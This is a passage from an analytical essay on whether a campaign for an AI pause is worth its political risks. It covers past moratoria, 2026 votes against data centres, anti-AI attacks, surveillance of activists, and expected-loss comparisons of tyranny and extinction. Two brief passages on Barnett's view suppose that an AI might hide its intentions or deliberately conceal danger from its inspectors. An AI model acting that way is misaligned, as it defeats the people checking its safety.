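In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His examples include moratoria on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. He also cites Germany's 2011 shutdown of nuclear reactors as a temporary halt that became permanent.

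| Halt | Barnett's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed most of the work |
| Gain-of-function research, United States, 2014 | Soon lifted | The government resumed funding in 2017, then suspended it for dangerous work in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Became an indefinite ban | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963 |
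| Human cloning, from the late 1990s | Became an indefinite ban | Many countries passed laws against it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Became an indefinite ban | The government made a three-month halt permanent |

Two of these cases are less clear than Barnett suggests. The 1958 halt on nuclear tests collapsed after less than three years, before any treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union then exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The 1963 treaty let countries continue testing underground, so weapons development went on. Restrictions on gain-of-function research returned in 2025, which shows that lifting a moratorium does not settle the matter for good.

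Barnett picked these cases as illustrations, so counting them would not show how likely a temporary halt is to become permanent. They do suggest that a halt is more likely to last when few people gain from ending it or when good substitutes exist. The biologists who stopped recombinant DNA research wanted to resume it themselves, and they had the clear task of agreeing on safety rules. Few people had much to gain from human cloning. Nuclear weapons designers could still test underground, and Germany had other sources of electricity. Rich AI companies and their many customers would push for a pause to end, and much of what AI does has no equally good substitute.

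Barnett nevertheless expects an AI pause to be extended by default. He doubts that anyone could strictly prove that a new system is safe, because it might hide its intentions. He also thinks governments would be afraid to end a long pause, because companies might make up the missed progress almost overnight.

The recombinant DNA case partly addresses his worry about proof. The biologists matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and relaxed the rules as they gained experience, without ever proving that their work was safe. A pause that ends when specified precautions are in place is much more likely to end than one that requires proof of safety. But people who fear deceptive AI have reason to demand stronger evidence, because an AI, unlike a microbe, might deliberately hide danger from its inspectors.

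### Was dystopia the usual result?

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* compares predictions about an AI ban with what happened to other restricted technologies. No nuclear power station begun in the United States after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomic. Other industries continued to grow. In the paper's thought experiment, someone told in 1978 about this coming gap might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an oppressive world authority.

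AI Impacts lists other technologies that societies have held back without a global police state. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented much of the research into geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate. Regulators have almost ended trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test vaccines. China imprisoned a scientist who had created gene-edited babies.

The essay also disputes Barnett's assumption that research would move to a country without a ban. Most industries make their breakthroughs in a few places that combine skilled people, money and the rule of law, and such places are hard to recreate elsewhere. For example, Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Copying an invention is much easier, so a ban is more likely to work if it comes before the invention.

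This evidence has limits, some of which AI Impacts acknowledges. Most of the halts it discusses have lasted about fifty years, so they reveal little about a halt of a thousand. AI Impacts argues that a police state would not be the obvious way to sustain even a halt that long, because any institution that lasts a thousand years has to persuade each new generation to keep it. Its list also consists mostly of restrictions that worked and omits Prohibition, which falls somewhere between muddling along and dystopia. American regulation did not stop nuclear power elsewhere, as China has built dozens of reactors since the 1990s. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that a democracy can restrict a technology and stay free than that one country's restrictions can stop the technology worldwide.

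### How AI differs

AI could be worth far more to a country that ignored a ban than any of these technologies. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and nobody needed cloning to run an economy. Barnett thinks a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. AI Impacts replies that governments cannot know this in advance, because promoters of every new technology make large promises. That reply was stronger in 2023, when governments and businesses had several fewer years of experience with AI. They still do not know whether AI will bring anything like the wealth Barnett describes, but they now have more reason to take the possibility seriously.

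How easily people can hide AI depends on what a government bans. Training the most advanced systems still takes large data centres, which are hard to conceal, though not as hard as a nuclear power station. A finished model is easier to smuggle than alcohol, because it is a file that people can copy and send across a border in minutes. For now, a ban on the largest training runs would be more like nuclear regulation, with inspectors dealing with a few big companies. If a government banned owning or using AI, enforcement would be more like Prohibition, because agents would have to search private computers and millions of users would have a reason to help suppliers evade the law.

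## Opposition to AI at the polls and in violent attacks, 2025 and 2026

Opponents of AI have won most of their victories against data centres, which are hard to hide from neighbours or inspectors. In 2025 and 2026, voters in dozens of American towns chose to restrict data centres, usually by large margins. In the same years, a few people attacked, or allegedly planned to attack, people and places connected with AI.

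### How Americans voted

In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the effect of data centres on household bills was a major issue in the campaign. Fortune (2025) cited a September poll in which only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, but noted that no exit poll yet showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

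In April 2026, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to make the city get their approval before creating large tax districts of the kind used to subsidise developers. That same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out the incumbents on their city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. Both places are in counties that vote Republican, as Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes. Later in the year, Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in a public vote, with 88 per cent in favour. Only another public vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

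The biggest test at the polls was the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when localities in ten states voted on measures about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects.

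Other published counts differ, mainly because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of 47 measures decided by voters between the start of the year and 4 November, with 46 results favouring limits. The six extra votes took place before November. An earlier version of Ballotpedia's list, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, already included the Port Washington vote.

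The figure of 44 out of 47 is probably a mistake. It comes from an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for More Perfect Union, a media outlet that campaigns against corporate power. The article also says that all but one of the 47 measures passed and that eight were still being counted, which cannot all be true. The article may have combined Ballotpedia's total for the year with a consultancy's count of 44 restrictions approved in November, which appears in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The most reliable figures are 40 of 41 for election day and 46 of 47 for the year so far. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide more measures in December.

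These majorities are large, but they come from a small and unusual group of places. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77 per cent of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms, so only a tiny fraction of the electorate voted on these measures. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which means many of the votes were in places where opponents had already organised.

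National surveys avoid that problem and still find a majority against data centres. In August 2026, researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) asked 1,000 American adults about construction in their own communities. Sixty-five per cent opposed it, including 67 per cent of independents and, unusually for an issue in American politics, majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (52 per cent).

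### Votes on buildings, not on AI research

The local measures regulate land, water and electricity, and someone who voted for them might be happy for companies to train more powerful AI elsewhere. Many capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or stopped approvals for a fixed period such as 180 days. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) reported that some required public hearings. One of the strictest, in Kansas, placed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six places that banned construction outright.

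A typical limit falls far short of a pause. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so a 25-megawatt site could run around 18,000 of them. MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster of more than 16 under international monitoring. A town could therefore enforce its new limit strictly and still host a site with more than a thousand times as many chips as the treaty would allow without monitoring.

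The reasons people give also have little to do with superintelligence. When The Conversation's researchers asked respondents to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One respondent in this last group wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what some campaigners for a pause demand. But most people who distrust an industry want something milder than a halt.

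In an exit poll cited by Slade and colleagues, 67 per cent of respondents thought AI would hurt society. That makes support for some restraint plausible, but the poll doesn't show whether people want a pause, a tax, better unemployment insurance or rules for chatbots. Voters were closely split on one measure aimed at technology billionaires. According to Javaid, a proposed 5 per cent tax on Californian fortunes above $1 billion was still too close to call two days after the election.

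Voters also did not necessarily elect a Congress that wants a pause. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of the outgoing Congress from 1, for sceptics of AI, to 5, for its boosters. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centres, but the parties were close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. A few new members do care about AI safety. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) names Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota among the safety advocates who had won or were about to win.

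Building restrictions could still slow AI, even if voters did not intend that. Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the American capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. But most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, and most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block building permanently.

### Texas, and whether AI decided the elections

Texas accounts for 41 per cent of the planned capacity for 2028. In November, Gina Hinojosa beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and became the first Democrat to win the office in more than thirty years. She had promised to stop data-centre construction until the state passed laws on its effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislature's next session ends in mid-2027.

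After years of encouraging developers to come, Abbott had himself paused new data-centre connections to the electricity grid during an audit, according to Slade and colleagues. Hinojosa's voters also had other reasons to want a change, including the cost of living. No published evidence separates the effect of her moratorium from that of other factors.

The same difficulty applies nationally. Democrats won control of Congress, and many reporters gave AI some of the credit. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In a poll published the day after the election, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. But people can name several major factors, and someone who would have voted Democratic anyway can sincerely include AI.

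The Conversation's survey provides somewhat better evidence. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This could mean that the issue won votes for Democrats, or that committed Democrats picked up their dislike of data centres from their party's campaign. The researchers claim only that the issue may have contributed.

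Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had recorded had pro-AI ratings. This would be weak evidence that support for AI contributed to their defeats if most of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ratings, and the party's average suggests that many did. The president's party has also lost House seats in almost every midterm since the 1930s.

Ohio's Senate race shows how hard it is to attribute a result to data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won by about five points in a state that Donald Trump had carried three times, after adverts that called his opponent "the face of data centers". But voters already knew Brown well, because he had been a senator for Ohio for 18 years until 2025. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute had found that 55 per cent of Ohioans opposed local data centres, warned FOX 2 Detroit against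 attributing the result directly to the issue. Ruddock likewise notes that one issue rarely decides a statewide or national race, and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns.

Money does not explain the results well. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly all the ballot measures, even though they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's estimate cited by Capital B. In the candidates' races, opponents of data centres had plenty of money too. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on adverts against data centres.

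However much opposition to AI contributed to the result, this was ordinary democratic politics. Citizens collected signatures, towns voted, and the losers can campaign to reverse the decisions.

### The attacks of 2026

Early on 6 April 2026, the week of the votes in Port Washington and Festus, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had recently backed a data-centre project. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS". According to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), the note was the only immediate evidence of a motive. Writing in June, Abrams named no suspect and described no link to any organisation. Many of Gibson's constituents had opposed the project peacefully. Peaceful opposition can succeed in Indianapolis, where a council committee voted 11 to 2 in November against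 about $113 million in tax breaks for a data centre.

Four days after the shooting, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that described AI as a threat to humanity and listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written online about the risk of extinction from AI. If the allegations are true, his motive was fear of what AI would do to humanity.

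He had a slight link to organised campaigning. Transformer reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over a couple of years under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the fictional war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Nobody has alleged that PauseAI knew of a plan or encouraged one. In June, Abrams still described the attack as alleged and reported no conviction.

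Within two days of the firebombing, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Without evidence of their motive, there is no good reason to count the shooting as an attack on AI.

In June the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event in front of the White House with explosive drones. The plot's connection with AI is weak. An affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group, and one of that group's many complaints was that data centres were using up communities' water. Even if every allegation is true, data centres may have had nothing to do with the choice of target. Abrams's account does not report a verdict.

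In Germany, a far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") sabotaged a Tesla factory near Berlin in 2024 and called Elon Musk a "techno-fascist". In January 2026 a letter in the group's name claimed responsibility for an arson attack that cut off electricity to about 45,000 households in Berlin. The authorities later offered a reward of €1 million for information about the culprits. The group has mainly targeted the power supply and large companies, and it has no known link to the campaign for a pause on AI.

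Abrams writes that anti-technology violence is accelerating. That may be right, but the American evidence consists of two attacks with fairly clear motives and one alleged plot with a doubtful motive, all within about ten weeks. That is too few incidents to establish a trend, though they do show that at least one person was willing to shoot at an elected official's home over a data centre.

### Explaining anti-technology violence

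In his book *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence, finds anti-technology extremism among anarchists, radical environmentalists and eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with racism. These groups disagree about almost everything else, but all see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another and reduce people to cogs. They therefore conclude that repairing one part achieves nothing and that the whole system has to be dismantled. The best-known anti-technology extremist is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 and argued that industrial society had escaped human control.

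*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), which Abrams wrote for GNET, a research network on extremism, distinguishes people whose ultimate aim is to destroy technology from extremists who add hostility to technology to some other cause. The attack on Altman's house, as prosecutors might describe it, fits the first category, although the target was one technology and not industrial society. Vulkangruppe fits the second better because its hatred of Musk is part of a wider hostility to capitalism.

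Lubrano's account also helps to separate extremists from campaigners. A demand for regulation is poor evidence of extremism, because someone who asks for safety tests, a licensing agency or a treaty assumes that institutions can control technology, which believers in the mega-machine deny. Many supporters of a pause are enthusiastic about other technologies, and some work in the AI industry.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, another scholar of political violence, tries to explain why AI might produce violence without help from an older ideology. He identifies three kinds of grievance:

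- **The economic order.** AI changes who has work and who gets rich. A designer who loses clients to an image generator has a grievance of this kind.
- **The power of the state and other institutions.** Governments and companies use AI to watch people and make decisions about them.
- **Social and personal life.** AI can damage relationships and people's sense of who they are, for instance when a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot.

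Two conditions make these grievances more dangerous. One is an "accountability gap", where it is unclear who should answer for the harm AI does. If software wrongly stops a family's benefits, the agency can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the company that trained the model, and the family may have nobody to sue. The other is a "tempo problem", where the technology changes much faster than regulators or courts can respond.

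Abrams thinks both conditions are severe in the United States because the government and technology companies have grown so close. In 2025 only 17 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who trust neither have little reason to expect a complaint to achieve anything.

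This explanation is plausible, but it explains anger better than violence. Tens of millions of people have these grievances, and almost none of them attack anyone. GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But agreeing with violence in a survey is much easier than committing it, and a third factor, such as general despair about politics, could cause both attitudes. Fear of extinction also does not fit neatly into the three categories, because the harm has not happened yet. The tempo problem may explain Moreno-Gama's alleged motive better than any of the grievances.

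The timing of the Indianapolis shooting also fits poorly with the theory that people turn to violence only when politics is closed to them. In the same week, voters elsewhere were defeating data centres at the polls. The gunman may not have known about those votes, or may have thought them irrelevant to Indianapolis, but the case does not show that the theory is right.

Abrams recommends that governments respond to the public's legitimate concerns and that police focus on signs of violent intent. Temporary moratoriums on data centres, which 14 states were considering in June, might ease some of the pressure. Majorities opposed local data centres regardless of the attacks, which weakens the objection that concessions made soon after an attack reward the attacker. A government that ignored those majorities because of one gunman would give him more influence than he deserves.

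### Watching the opponents

PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's house and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". But Transformer quotes people outside the AI safety groups who joked about the firebomb under their own names, and one who asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Most of these people will never hurt anyone, but a potential attacker who reads their comments may expect to be treated as a hero.

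Abrams cites reports that American law enforcement agencies also monitor nonviolent local opposition to data centres as a potential threat to national security. The Justice Department has meanwhile argued that Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security. Together, these positions could turn a dispute about a data centre's noise into a security matter. Police have good reason to look for people planning another shooting, but residents who expect officers to record their names may stay away from planning meetings, which would leave the meetings to people who don't care about the consequences of being recorded.

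Governments have done worse to earlier movements. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI, through its COINTELPRO programme, infiltrated lawful political groups and tried to discredit their leaders, including Martin Luther King. Long before that, the British government used spies against the Luddites. There is no published evidence that American agencies have done anything similar to opponents of AI.

In September 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was tracking activists near its executives and offices and trying to predict incidents. The article, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), relied on job advertisements and interviews with the company's security managers. One advertisement sought a specialist to investigate threats that included terrorism, crime and "activism". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime'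 System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, a security manager had also said on a podcast that Samdesk, a company that detects risks, warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that protesters had changed their schedule, which allowed an executive to avoid them.

Anthropic rejected the article's headline and framing. It denied building, or ever claiming to build, a predictive system to monitor activists, and described the work as ordinary physical security to protect its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera* adds that the company did not dispute the wording of the advertisement but said activism was one of many risks such a team follows. However, Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* quotes an Anthropic security official as saying the goal was "proactive, predictive and preventive" intelligence about threats.

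The evidence shows that Anthropic looks for threats in advance and that its security staff follow protests, which is less than The American Prospect claims. Nobody has shown that the company has a system for predicting which activists will commit crimes, or that it has tried to stop a lawful protest. Steering an executive around a demonstration does not violate anyone's rights, and the list allegedly found in Moreno-Gama's backpack gives AI companies a good reason to take precautions.

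A man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Clubic dates this to August 2026, but Common Dreams dates it to 2025. Anthropic told the San Francisco police five days later but, citing internal policy, would not show them the full conversation. Police did not arrest the man, who said he had been joking. Few people would want a company to ignore such a message, but officers who can't read the original have to trust the company's summary, and so does the person it names. The law professor Eric Goldman said that companies may be liable if they fail to report a real threat, and that growing public hatred will push them to report people who pose no threat.

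### Signs of capture and radicalisation

A movement's direction is easier to judge from what its members and leaders do than from how angry they sound. The table lists signs that would suggest opposition to AI was moving towards capture, extremism or repression, and shows whether each was present in November 2026.

| Sign | Present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader changes the movement's demands and supporters go along | No | The groups have no common leader and still make different demands |
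| One party takes over the cause | Partly | Democrats campaigned on it and won, but 52 per cent of Republicans also oppose local data centres |
| A halt continues at one official's discretion | Not yet | Monterey Park's ban lasts until voters reverse it; Hinojosa's planned halt depends on new laws |
| Supporters back a leader who defies courts or elections | No | No such case is known |
| Main organisations excuse violence | No | PauseAI and other safety groups condemned it |
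| A campaign group organises attacks | No | The suspects in the United States had no known accomplices in such a group, and Vulkangruppe is not part of the campaign for a pause |
| Individuals attack people in the cause's name | Yes | The Indianapolis shooting and, allegedly, the firebombing of Altman's house |
| Members of the public celebrate attackers | Yes | Reactions on social media in April |
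| Speakers describe AI developers as traitors | Yes, in places | Geoffrey Miller's speech at NatCon in 2025 |
| Authorities treat lawful opponents as a security threat | Yes, according to press reports | Police monitoring of opposition to data centres |

The signs of radicalisation so far come from individuals, online crowds and one prominent speaker. They are a reason to protect likely targets, but they fall far short of an organised violent movement. Moderates can benefit from a radical flank only if the public sees the two as separate, so it matters that the main groups keep condemning attacks. The most alarming change would be if a large organisation began to defend attackers or raise money for them.

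Capture is harder to spot, because a politician who wants to exploit a cause looks much like one who believes in it. Texas may soon provide a test. If Hinojosa imposes her moratorium and the legislature fails to pass the laws she wants by mid-2027, she will have to lift it, ask legislators to extend it, or try to continue it on her own authority. Supporters who want data centres stopped might welcome the third option, and a court might then have to decide whether a governor has that power.

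## How to weigh a political catastrophe against an AI catastrophe

Signs of capture or radicalisation can warn that a movement is becoming dangerous. They can't show how much danger is worth accepting if the same movement might prevent a catastrophe. That takes a comparison of expected losses, in which each outcome counts for its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. A campaign for a pause is worth its political risks if

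*p* × *E* > *b* × [*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L*] + *D*.

The left side is the benefit. The campaign wins a pause with probability *p*, and the pause lowers the risk of extinction by *E*. On the right, *W* is the rise in the risk of lasting tyranny if the campaign wins, and *L* is the rise if it loses. The number *b* is the badness of tyranny as a fraction of the badness of extinction, and *D* is the expected loss from getting the benefits of AI later. All of these are changes relative to a world with no campaign.

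### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of winning a pause that would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. On average, the campaign reduces that risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction and delay does no harm, the campaign does as much harm as good when it raises the risk of tyranny by 3 percentage points.

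| Added tyranny risk if the campaign wins | Added tyranny risk if it loses | Average | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | Yes |
| 10 points | 1 point | 3.7 points | No |
| 6 points | 3 points | 3.9 points | No |

The last row shows how much a defeat can matter. This campaign has a 70 per cent chance of losing, so any harm left by a defeat, such as a few violent followers or new police powers to deal with them, counts more than twice as much as the same harm after a victory. In the first row, a defeat that added a little over 1.7 points instead of 1 would cancel the benefit.

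With the political risks in the first row, the campaign is worth running only if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of success, because below that it mostly produces the harms of failure.

### When a pause also prevents tyranny

The table includes only the risk of tyranny that a pause adds. People who fear AI-assisted coups would object that a pause also removes some. Suppose that enforcing the pause adds 10 points, as in the second row, but that the pause also cuts the risk of somebody using advanced AI to seize power by 4 points. The net rise after a victory is then 6 points, the average falls from 3.7 to 2.5, and the campaign is worth it. Any cut of more than about 2.3 points would be enough to make it so.

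The sign can also change in the other direction. Suppose enforcement adds only 6 points, but lawmakers exempt the armed forces, which makes a coup 3 points more likely. A victory then adds 9 points and the average is 3.4, so a campaign that was worth running becomes one to avoid.

Supporters can count the 4-point reduction only if governments use the pause to change the rules for military AI, because otherwise the pause only delays the danger.

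### Can people undo the tyranny?

People disagree about *b* mostly because they disagree about how long the tyranny would last. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In such a dystopia, humanity would survive but permanently lose its chance of a good future.

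A tyranny that ends is an enormous disaster, but a smaller one than extinction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. That equals a little over 1 per cent of the people now alive, all of whom would die in an extinction.

Suppose a temporary tyranny is 2 per cent as bad as extinction, to allow for the survivors' misery, and a permanent one is 80 per cent as bad. If one tyranny in ten is permanent, tyranny is on average about 10 per cent as bad as extinction, and the campaign in the example could add 15 percentage points of tyranny risk before it did more harm than good. The average would reach 50 per cent only if more than six in ten tyrannies were permanent. The example's assumption that tyranny is half as bad as extinction is therefore already pessimistic about how often tyranny becomes permanent.

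*Stable totalitarianism* notes that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states. Advanced AI could weaken all three threats. It could find resisters before they organise and keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions. A state that used AI to dominate every other country would have no foreign army to fear. Totalitarian states can survive such threats even without AI. North Korea's ruling family, for example, has passed power from father to son twice.

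A tyranny that grew out of a genuine halt would lack these tools, so it would probably have a lower *b* than one that grew out of AI. A 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a tyranny 20 per cent as bad as extinction would matter less than a 4-point fall in the probability of one 70 per cent as bad.

Some people would put *b* much higher, and someone who thinks permanent subjection to a cruel ruler is worse than death could put it above 1. In the first row of the table, the campaign stops being worthwhile once tyranny is more than 60 per cent as bad as extinction. Evidence about how dictatorships end is relevant to choosing *b*, but no evidence can settle it.

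### What forecasters have published

There are many estimates of the risk from AI, and they vary a lot. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) reports that a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, found a median of about 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, which asked people to assume that AI would one day match humans in most professions. Overall, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent. Within this survey, the figure varied fourfold depending on which experts were asked, from 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association and 8 per cent among the most cited AI researchers to 24 per cent among people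 who attended conferences on human-level AI.

A more recent panel considered a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 70 per cent. Humanity would easily survive such an event, but it would probably make a pause easier to win and a hasty law more likely.

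Far fewer people have estimated the risk of permanent tyranny. In a "highly simplified calculation" for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare put it below 1 per cent. Althaus, who studies fanaticism, reports that Clare gave about 1 in 30,000 for a totalitarian regime that controls the world indefinitely. Althaus's own figure was considerably higher, but it was for any totalitarian regime that controls a non-trivial part of humanity's future, which is a broader category. He also said he had not thought much about it. Caplan's guess of 5 per cent covers a thousand years.

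An estimate of the total risk of permanent tyranny limits how dangerous a pause can be. Suppose someone thinks the risk from all causes is at most 1 per cent, and that a long worldwide halt has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the bottom of Barnett's range. The risk of permanent tyranny given a halt can then be at most 10 per cent, or the total would exceed 1 per cent. If a halt is 50 per cent likely, the limit is 2 per cent. With Clare's figure for the total and a 10 per cent chance of a halt, the limit is 1 in 3,000, and the political risk hardly matters. Anyone who fears that a halt would add 10 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny has to think Clare's figure is far too low.

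Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of estimates of existential risk, warned about the limits of such numbers. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the large survey of AI researchers and argues that the survey's methods look weaker than they are because people misunderstand them. That may be true, but even a well-run survey only measures opinions, and building AI systems doesn't train researchers to forecast how those systems will affect the world.

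A more basic problem is that all these figures are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, while the comparison depends on how much a campaign or a pause would change that likelihood. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and thinks a pause would remove most of it has a better reason to campaign than someone who puts it at 50 per cent and thinks a pause would barely help.

### The cost of waiting

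The worked example leaves out the harm of delay, which Bostrom estimates for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 more years to live. World life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. If everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability *x*. Launching then increases average remaining life if

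(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and most supporters of a pause want neither.

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the benefit of that year's risk reduction outweighs the harm of that year's deaths. The table lists some of the optimal delays he calculated.

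| Yearly fall in AI risk from safety research | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| A tenth | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Nine-tenths | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. Some results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by only a hundredth each year, launching at once is best in the simple model. If people also care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as well, launching at once is best again.

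The short delays in the table also depend on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 1 in 40 (2.5 per cent) chance of dying each year. The real death rate is only about 0.75 per cent, as Carlsmith noted. Most people with 40 years left will die near the end of that period, so far fewer people would die in the first few years of waiting than Bostrom's model assumes. With realistic death rates, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting for roughly a decade rather than eight months.

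The worked example can now include the life expectancy lost to delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, one point of extinction risk takes 14 years from each person's life expectancy, which is 1 per cent of 1,400. A year's delay at the real death rate takes about 9 years, as much as 0.6 points of extinction risk. The campaign in the first row of the earlier table had a margin of 0.25 points, and it causes a delay only if it wins, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Its margin would disappear if the pause lasted longer than about 16 months, or about four months at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent.

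The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months and at 25 per cent a year for the next year, before progress slows. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause at that point ranges from zero to 1.3 years. He would often speed up AI development until the system is finished, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system as they go, he thinks developers should launch after good results and wait after bad ones rather than fix a date in advance.

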